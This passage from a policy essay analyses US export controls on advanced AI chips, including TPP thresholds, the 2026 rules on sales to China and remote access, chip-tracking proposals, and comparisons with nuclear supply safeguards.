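Most of an AI chip's work consists of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Engineers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for this.

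Nvidia's H100 performs about 494.5 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

On 8-bit numbers it is about twice as fast, so the result hardly changes. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, and its TPP is the same. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 74 trillion operations:

2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

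Under the October 2023 thresholds, the strictest part of the entry covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also covered if its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small, fast chips.

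Another part of the entry covers weaker chips. It applies to those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and to those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia had evidently designed the H20 to avoid both tests. The chip has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. Its TPP was 32 points too low for the first test, and its density was 0.3 points too low for the second.

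In January 2026 BIS added a higher pair of limits, published in the Federal Register (2026), to decide which chips a Chinese buyer might still get. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data from memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The figures below use the manufacturers' published speeds:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2023 list | January 2026 policy for China |
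|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the thresholds | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Covered | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Covered | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Covered | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Covered | Presumption of denial |

BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips it would consider, and the limits are just above the MI325X's specifications. The bandwidth column also shows a weakness of the older test. When a chip runs a trained model, memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, so a control based on TPP alone understated the H20's capability for this use.

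### From a ban to conditional sales

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia kept the speed, slowed the connection and sold the resulting chip in China as the H800. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20. Brazil's Navy had avoided the "same type" clause in a similar way, by building centrifuges. The chip rules were easier to fix because BIS could change its thresholds without the consent of other suppliers or the buyer.

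In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide for AI chips and some model weights, with countries sorted into tiers. Industry and allied governments protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw or replace it for another eighteen months.

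Policy on sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there after all, and in July it said it would grant such licences. In December President Donald Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to China in return for 25% of the proceeds.

The rule of 15 January 2026 put this decision into effect by moving the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

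- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- The total computing power of that model sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received since its launch.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from each shipment there, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter declared.
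- The exporter must confirm that no military, intelligence or blacklisted user will receive the chips or remote access to them, and must describe how the buyer checks its own customers and protects the site.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

Nvidia may send China up to half as many H200s as it has sold to American customers, so further sales at home raise the limit. BIS wrote that it wanted to keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The condition therefore protects the American lead in computing but does not prevent any particular use of the chips. It also becomes tighter over time, because American customers are moving to newer models and will presumably buy fewer H200s.

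A separate proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed the tariff, a 25% duty on imports of a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200. Chips going from Taiwan to China must first enter the United States for testing, and the duty applies on entry. The US probably requires this route because its Constitution prohibits taxes on exports.

For most of the conditions, the exporter collects written descriptions and promises from its Chinese customer and passes them to BIS, which says it will check them by "any methods it deems appropriate". The rule creates no right to visit the buyer's data centre. In that respect it is closer to Canada's arrangement for CIRUS than to nuclear safeguards, although American officials do define the forbidden users in detail.

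BIS also kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese firm might therefore be allowed to receive H200s in Shanghai but would probably be refused the same chips in Malaysia.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A company can use an AI chip in another country by renting time on it, sending data over a network and downloading the results. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not state whether this covered a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the top importers of AI chips, far beyond what their economies would suggest.

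On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule on such rentals, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or passes on covered chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and the other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and the per-chip TPP worked out above gives 758.

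The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones that share work over a network. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s in Johor to a Chinese company and another 400 at its linked site in Jakarta to the same company. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but together they exceed the limit. If the two sites belonged to unconnected operators, the rule would apparently not count their chips together. A Chinese company could then still rent a good deal of computing power by using several operators. This arrangement would suit running finished models better than training a large one, because training needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly.

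The rule also applies after the chips are sold. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit must then get authorisation. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the operator will not explain, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users.

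The rule also requires licences for most shipments of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need licences unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies. BIS may also punish governments that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists options including import restrictions, a lower export-control status for the country and blacklisting of the foreign firms involved.

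The rule finally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the administration.

WilmerHale also doubts the legal basis. BIS had earlier advised companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. BIS now maintains that the October 2023 rule already prohibited supplying chips for such rentals. Data centres that were serving Chinese customers above the limit have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

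An operator in Malaysia could fairly compare this with Tarapur, where the United States changed the terms of supply long after the sale. The data centres have a weaker case than India, which had a written contract, because they relied on official advice and a gap in the wording. Their complaint is still reasonable, and other buyers of American chips will have noticed how quickly a permitted use came to be treated as a past violation.

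### After the Shenzhen meeting

China objected at once. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

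Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That week Trump told Fox News that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the chip disputes are unresolved and that the presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December. Their countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

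China can also retaliate by restricting its own exports. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November. The countries that bought reactors in the 1970s rarely had anything comparable to withhold.

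The rule was still in force on 1 December 2026, and the Chinese commerce ministry still listed it among its complaints, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. BIS is taking public comments until mid-January and could revise the rule afterwards.

### The other suppliers

The chip rules would achieve little in the long run if China could buy the machines to make equivalent chips itself. A chip factory prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it, and the Dutch government has never let ASML deliver one to China. ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon make older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. A manufacturer can still produce fairly advanced chips with these by printing a layer in several passes, but at a higher cost and with more defects.

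The United States began controlling exports of its chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and revised the terms in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). American toolmakers then risked losing orders to foreign rivals, as nuclear exporters had feared losing orders to France. After talks with Washington, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring them for more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines that September and expanded the requirement a year later. Each government wrote its own list, and neither named China as the target.

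In December 2024, the United States put more pressure on other governments through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extended US controls to more foreign-made equipment. The rule exempted Japanese and Dutch equipment, because those governments had their own controls, but not equipment from South Korea or Taiwan.

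South Korea matters most for memory. SK Hynix and Samsung lead the market for high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. BIS controlled exports of this memory in the same rule. Both companies also run factories in China that use American equipment. In 2025 the United States replaced their standing permission to bring in this equipment with annual approvals, which give US officials a regular occasion to ask for cooperation.

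Taiwan's role is to monitor what its factories make and for whom. In 2024 researchers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found silicon from TSMC, although US rules had barred Huawei from ordering there since 2020. Another company had apparently placed the order. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways to show this. According to Holland & Knight, designers from Taiwan can still qualify as "authorized", but those from Israel cannot unless BIS has already approved them individually. In June 2025 Taiwan's government itself began to require export permits for sales to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

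These measures amount to a fairly broad refusal to supply, but they are not based on a common text. The closest equivalent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states have agreed on lists of dual-use goods since 1996. It decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block additions, and Taiwan does not belong to it. No agreement commits the chip suppliers to attach the same conditions to a sale, or to turn down an order that another of them has refused. The nuclear suppliers, including France, had agreed on both points at least in outline by 1978.

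The United States relies on its own law and on other countries' need for American technology, rather than on an agreement with other suppliers. This is faster than persuading a group, and no other supplier has a veto. But it gives foreign firms a reason to avoid the law by replacing American components. It also depends on decisions in Washington, and other governments had little say when the United States began to license H200s for China.

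### How China has responded

Smuggling is the hardest response to measure. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Court cases like this one are solid evidence, but they cover only the smuggling that investigators found. People outside the trade know little about its total size, so estimates are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

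Some suspected diversion involves ordinary data-centre companies. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based operator, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. No court has ruled on the allegations. Singh writes in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism because his department did not blacklist the company.

Renting is probably the larger channel. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that works on US technology policy, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The projections were made before the November rule took effect and depend on guesses about smuggled and Chinese-made chips.

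At least one recipient country is starting to monitor AI chips more closely. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

China also makes its own AI chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Neither number is very reliable, because Kessler had a policy to defend, the Bloomberg figure was a plan, and Huawei does not publish its output. Chip counts also don't reflect that Chinese chips are slower than American ones.

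Software may hold China back as much as chip manufacturing does. According to Singh, the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, while other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Engineers who switch to another chip have to rewrite and retest a lot of code.

The Chinese government has sometimes restricted American chips more tightly than the US government has. In January 2026, as the United States moved to allow H200 sales to China, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told customs agents to block the chips. Later that month, Reuters reported that China had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for a few large companies. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. China was probably trying to protect demand for domestic chips while letting its leading developers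 import the American chips they needed.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in its third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s, more than a hundred times the number that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese customers without affecting its own supply.

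On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and expected no further revenue from them. She gave no reason. Nvidia had just lost its long-time chief executive, Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of sales to China, in a scandal that also involved allegations about Megaspeed, and the board was setting up a committee on national security and export controls. The American licences remain available in principle, so shipments could resume with little warning.

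### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Supporters of the controls can point to the behaviour of Chinese companies, which rent chips in Malaysia, pay smugglers' prices and keep using Nvidia's software although their own government wants them to stop. Few would do this if they could get enough good chips at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to support American policy, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

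Those who think the controls leak want to tighten them. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule for ending loopholes that China had exploited "for years". He thereby conceded that Chinese developers had access to advanced chips during those years, which makes it harder to argue that the earlier rules achieved much.

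Critics answer that Chinese models have kept improving. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and many saw it as a major step towards matching the best American systems. Chinese models with openly available weights have also become popular with small American businesses because they are cheap. Huang argued for years that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. Some critics add that refusing to sell chips creates competitors. When BIS collected comments on its first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Buyers of nuclear fuel made the same complaint, and Argentina's secret enrichment plant gave it some support.

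But China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, as India had sought nuclear independence before 1974. The controls on chips encourage China to make its own, but the controls on chipmaking equipment make that harder. Huawei's suppliers need machines that only one foreign company makes, or must manage with worse ones, while Argentina could build its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu without any such machine.

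The models are ambiguous evidence because nobody outside the companies knows for certain which chips trained them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. He described this as the result of his own research, and no government or court has confirmed it. If he is right, the controls failed to keep the chips from four of the developers that mattered most. It would also mean that these developers could not, or would not, reach this level with Chinese chips, so effective controls might slow them considerably.

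As with Pakistan's centrifuges, we also cannot observe what would have happened without the controls. Most plausibly, they have reduced Chinese companies' computing power and raised its price, but have affected their best models less. A developer short of chips can give most of them to one important training run and use fewer elsewhere, for example by serving fewer customers or running fewer experiments.

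The November rule should make the effect easier to see. If renting supplies a quarter of China's capacity and data centres comply by February 2027, Chinese developers will have to replace a large amount of computing power within months, and delays or higher prices should show up during 2027. If neither appears, either the estimates of renting were too high or the chips are still reaching Chinese users by other routes.

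## Which nuclear supply conditions could be applied to chips

The American chip rules already contain close relatives of several nuclear supply conditions, but nothing like IAEA inspection. Some researchers think governments could borrow more. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Several of them treat chips like plutonium and enriched uranium, as the scarce input that governments should control. In early December 2026 the nearest chip versions of the main nuclear measures stood as follows:

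| Nuclear measure | Chip version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger list | Performance thresholds | In force |
| IAEA safeguards as a condition of sale | Chip registry, location checks, data-centre inspection | Run by the seller so far; a US bill is pending |
| Supplier's consent to retransfer | Re-export licences and duties that continue after the sale | In force |
| Restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants | Restraint in selling lithography tools | In force under separate national rules |
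| Equipment designed for easier inspection | Security features in the chip | In some new chips, but not compulsory |
| Fuel supply in place of a plant | Rented computing in place of chips | Available, with new US limits for Chinese firms |

### A threshold that has to keep moving

The amount of uranium-235 that a bomb needs does not change from year to year, so the suppliers' 20% enrichment limit has stayed useful since 1978. Chip limits have no such physical basis. A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 identified the fastest chips of 2023, but by January 2026 BIS was willing to consider allowing sales to China of chips with more than four times that performance. A threshold gradually covers ordinary products unless officials raise it, and each increase lets the buyer obtain more computing power.

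A control list for chips can be short. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Officials can therefore control these chips without restricting trade in phones and cars, whereas nuclear suppliers eventually had to control machine tools and carbon fibre.

A nuclear supplier could sell a listed item once the buyer had accepted safeguards. But an American chip exporter has to ask officials whether a particular buyer should have the chip at all, and their answer can change with the administration. A bill from Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would put part of that answer into law by requiring a licence for chips above one performance level and banning sales to countries of concern above a higher one. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances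 in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Congress could also block a licence by joint resolution, much as it can block an arms sale.

Congress had a similar power over uranium shipments to Tarapur. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both houses to block a licence under Mast's version. The ban would therefore limit a president who wanted to sell to China much more than the power to block licences would.

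### Inspection as a condition of sale

Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" adapts the NPT's export rule to chips. A new international AI agency would help set safeguards for the largest training runs and check that countries followed them. Participating suppliers would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that complied. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique number and enter it in a registry, and owners would document every later transfer. Auditors would check a random sample.

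This comes close to full-scope safeguards, because a country would have to regulate all its frontier AI development to qualify for imports. Belfield thinks five supplier states would be enough: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. Pakistan's search for centrifuge parts shows how much the number of manufacturers matters. But seven nuclear suppliers could not agree on full-scope safeguards in 1975, and a small group of chip suppliers might also disagree.

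Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology. According to Hatz, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and limit the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed outside. Current chip rules include little benefit-sharing. The NPT promised its members nuclear trade in return for inspection, but a country that tracks its American chips has no comparable right to buy more.

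Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors concentrate on what they call compute security. They want governments to know where advanced chips are, require licences for their sale and resale, and rely on features in the chips to prevent unauthorised use. This would not require a new agency, so the United States could start with its own exports.

### The Chip Security Act

The US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The act would require exporters to have a way to verify whether advanced chips have reached a forbidden destination, and would require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

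The sponsors of the Chip Security Act describe it as a mandate for location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The committee's text is looser, with a definition that would also accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would choose among the options, and ZDNet Korea reports that it could waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

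Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, objects that periodic audits would give a dishonest owner time to prepare, and says that nuclear inspections are random or at very short notice. In fact, routine IAEA inspections usually came with at least a day's notice, and at some plants a week's. The objection is still fair, because a data centre that had resold its chips might borrow others for the day of an announced audit. Inspectors would therefore need to check each chip's identity as well as count them.

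The act would give the department up to a year to require a mechanism, using techniques that were feasible on the day the act became law. This wording favours methods that work with existing chips. The act would also resemble facility safeguards, because its checks would follow the American chips and would not cover any Huawei processors in the same building.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had cleared the act for inclusion in the final annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which grew out of Mast's bill, and the Match Act, which deals with chipmaking tools. Congress had not yet voted on the package, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

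### How to locate a chip

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and the company did not confirm his account.

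One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server whose location is known. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, has secretly sent its chips to Shenzhen. A server in Singapore would be about 2,600 km away, so the chips could not answer it in less than about 26 milliseconds. Their new owner could delay the reply but not speed it up. The chip would also have to sign the reply with a secret key, so that another computer could not answer in its place.

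On 30 November Nvidia announced a partial version of such monitoring. It will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and customers can use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers sends data to an Nvidia service. Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins.

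The software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only for Blackwell and later models, so checks on H100s and H200s, which appear in known smuggling cases, will be weaker. Nvidia also depends on sales to the customers it is monitoring, which was not true of the government officials who inspected nuclear exports before the IAEA took over.

### Counting plutonium and counting chips

A rough calculation shows how chip accounting differs from nuclear accounting. Suppose a large reprocessing plant handles 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, and 1% of the fuel is plutonium. The plant separates 8,000 kg. One significant quantity, about enough for a bomb, is this share of its output:

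8 kg ÷ 8,000 kg = 0.1%

Suppose also that manufacturers make 10 million AI chips a year, and that a large training cluster uses 100,000:

100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1%

Both chip figures are round assumptions. If manufacturers made only 5 million chips, the share would be 2%. If a cluster of 20,000 chips were enough, the share would be 0.2% of the original 10 million. In each case someone would have to divert a larger share of the total than with plutonium.

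At this plant, the 1% measurement uncertainty of the early 1980s would come to 80 kg of plutonium, or ten significant quantities. Chips are separate, numbered objects, so counting them involves no such measurement error. The likely errors are clerical, because owners scrap chips, exchange them under warranty and resell them. If a registry lost track of 1% of a year's output, the missing chips could fill the assumed cluster. If it lost track of 0.1%, 10,000 chips would be missing, or a tenth of the cluster.

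Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips registered at a site is missing, and an inspector looks for *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose a data centre has registered 20,000 chips and secretly sold 200, or 1%. An inspector who checks for 300 of the registered chips, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has sold a tenth of the chips, 30 checks give roughly the same chance. At 20,000 chips per site, a year's output would fill 500 data centres, about as many places as the IAEA inspected in 1982. Real sites vary greatly in size, and Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters.

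A registry would also need to record computing power, because 100,000 H100s have about the same TPP as 44,000 of the newer B200s. It could allow more time to detect a diversion than plutonium accounting does, since whoever diverted the chips would still have to house, power and connect them, then spend weeks or months training a model. Deciding how many missing chips matter is harder, because a bomb requires a roughly fixed minimum of plutonium, while half a training cluster can still train a useful model. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers learned to train leading models with less computing power or on widely scattered chips.

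Even perfect accounting would not limit the chip sales that officials approve. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, enough for almost nine of the assumed clusters. The approvals far exceeded most estimates of yearly smuggling, although none of the chips had shipped by then and Nvidia later stopped its deliveries.

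### Resale and rented computing

Retransfer rules carry over to chips fairly easily, at least on paper. A foreign owner needs American permission to send a listed chip on to a restricted destination, and under the November 2026 rule, exporters must tell buyers that some later changes of use need permission too. Enforcement is harder than it was for reactors because servers are easy to ship and can pass through several traders. Lau and colleagues write that American officials investigated Megaspeed for months, but the Commerce Department did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026, after the allegations had become a public scandal.

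Nuclear suppliers also claimed rights over plutonium that a buyer made in a supplied reactor. The November rule has a similar provision. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train models for restricted companies. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by having another firm train the model and deliver it.

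Renting computing power can replace buying chips, much as Carter hoped guaranteed fuel would replace a Brazilian enrichment plant. A computing provider has more control than a fuel supplier. Uranium stays with the buyer after delivery, as it did at Tarapur and in Iraq, but a computing provider can cut off a customer within minutes. The customer also never holds a chip it could resell or take apart.

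Under this arrangement, the provider may not know who is behind a customer or what the customer is computing, and it cannot take back a model the customer has already downloaded. A government that fears dependence will still want its own chips, as Brazil wanted its own uranium enrichment.

American policy has partly worked against this approach. Officials approved hundreds of thousands of chips for delivery to China and then, six months later, restricted rentals of more than about 750 chips' worth of computing power in third countries. Judging by the nuclear precedent, the opposite order would make more sense, with the equipment kept where the supplier can supervise it. The American choice is easier to defend if the rentals were unsupervised, as some operators' seem to have been. National Law Review notes that BIS will review applications for larger rentals case by case, so the agency could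 still make supervision a condition of approval.

It is still unclear whether BIS has the authority to do this. A bill on remote access passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act now includes provisions on remote access, which could give the rule a firmer legal basis.

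### Lithography tools

Nuclear suppliers succeeded most clearly in controlling exports of complete reprocessing plants. Advanced lithography machines are similar in that few companies make them and buyers need years of help to use them well. They may be even better suited to control, because a factory with old lithography tools can make only AI chips that are slower or more expensive than the ones its competitors use, and the gap may grow. A primitive centrifuge plant, by contrast, can still produce weapons-grade uranium if its owner waits long enough.

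The Match Act would tighten these controls by first having American officials negotiate matching rules with allies whose companies make the tools. If the talks failed, the administration would impose American controls on the foreign firms. Kissinger had to promise France that Washington would not apply such pressure. Washington has more leverage over ASML and its Japanese competitors because they depend on American technology. These companies also have more to lose than Saint-Gobain, which stood to lose a single contract. ASML has told investors to expect about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

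An earlier draft of the act would have barred these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The revised version lets them do so with American permission. This is probably an improvement, because engineers who visit a factory can see how its owner uses the machines, just as French engineers kept their government informed about Pakistan's reprocessing plant. The supplier can also withdraw its staff later. However, maintenance helps the factory produce more chips.

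### Security features in the chip

The London guidelines encouraged manufacturers to design sensitive plants so that inspectors could check them easily. Chip designers could go further and build some of the checking into the product. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a separate processor would monitor the AI chip and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on how much computing a training run may use. A secure enclosure around both would resist tampering. The rules could be updated, and buyers could examine the design to check that it did nothing else.

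Belfield describes a simpler way to check whether a data centre is hiding a training run. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with unreported work may fail to answer in time. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use, but nothing about the customer's data. This could weaken one objection to inspections, that inspectors might steal trade secrets. The American drug industry raised the same fear in the 1990s when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

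Such features would not be present in the millions of chips already in use. The owner of a new chip could also spend months in a laboratory trying to defeat its protections, and one successful method might work on every chip of that model. Nuclear inspectors also faced tampering, but they returned regularly to check their seals.

Buyers may also fear that an inspection feature could be used to spy on them or shut down their chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia has said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." IAEA cameras belonged to an international agency whose members included the buyers, while an American company or the US government would probably control the first such features on chips. An open design would help, but buyers would still need to confirm that the chip they received matched it.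 The Chip Security Act avoids part of this dispute because the committee's version does not require remote shutdown.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many critics object that AI is general-purpose, whereas nuclear suppliers were trying to prevent a particular weapon. The objection is strongest against inspection. An IAEA inspector who finds all the plutonium in place knows that nobody has put it in a bomb, but an inspector who finds every chip in place still doesn't know whether a customer is using them to recommend videos or design missiles. It is also hard to separate these uses by choosing the buyer. The approvals for China included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two consumer internet companies that the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

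A chip registry could help enforce a limit on how much computing power a country or company has, because inspectors would not need to know what the chips were doing. Such a limit is a weaker control than nuclear safeguards and would also restrict harmless uses.

Belfield argues that buyers can't stockpile the best chips for long, since newer ones soon overtake them. A supplier who stops selling therefore gains influence each year, without having to recover the chips it has already sold. But older chips still run models and support research, and demand for H100s continued years after their release in 2022. Plutonium remains usable for far longer than chips, so safeguards on it have to last for decades, while suppliers could perhaps drop a chip from the registry after five or ten years.

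Nuclear suppliers also faced commercial pressure, since West Germany's nuclear sale to Brazil was the country's largest export order ever. But the chip market is much larger, and a few companies have a strong interest in keeping it open. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign to strip the defence bill of a measure that would have given American customers priority. Common rules for all sellers, as in the London guidelines, would help with foreign competition, but Nvidia's main complaint is losing the Chinese market altogether.

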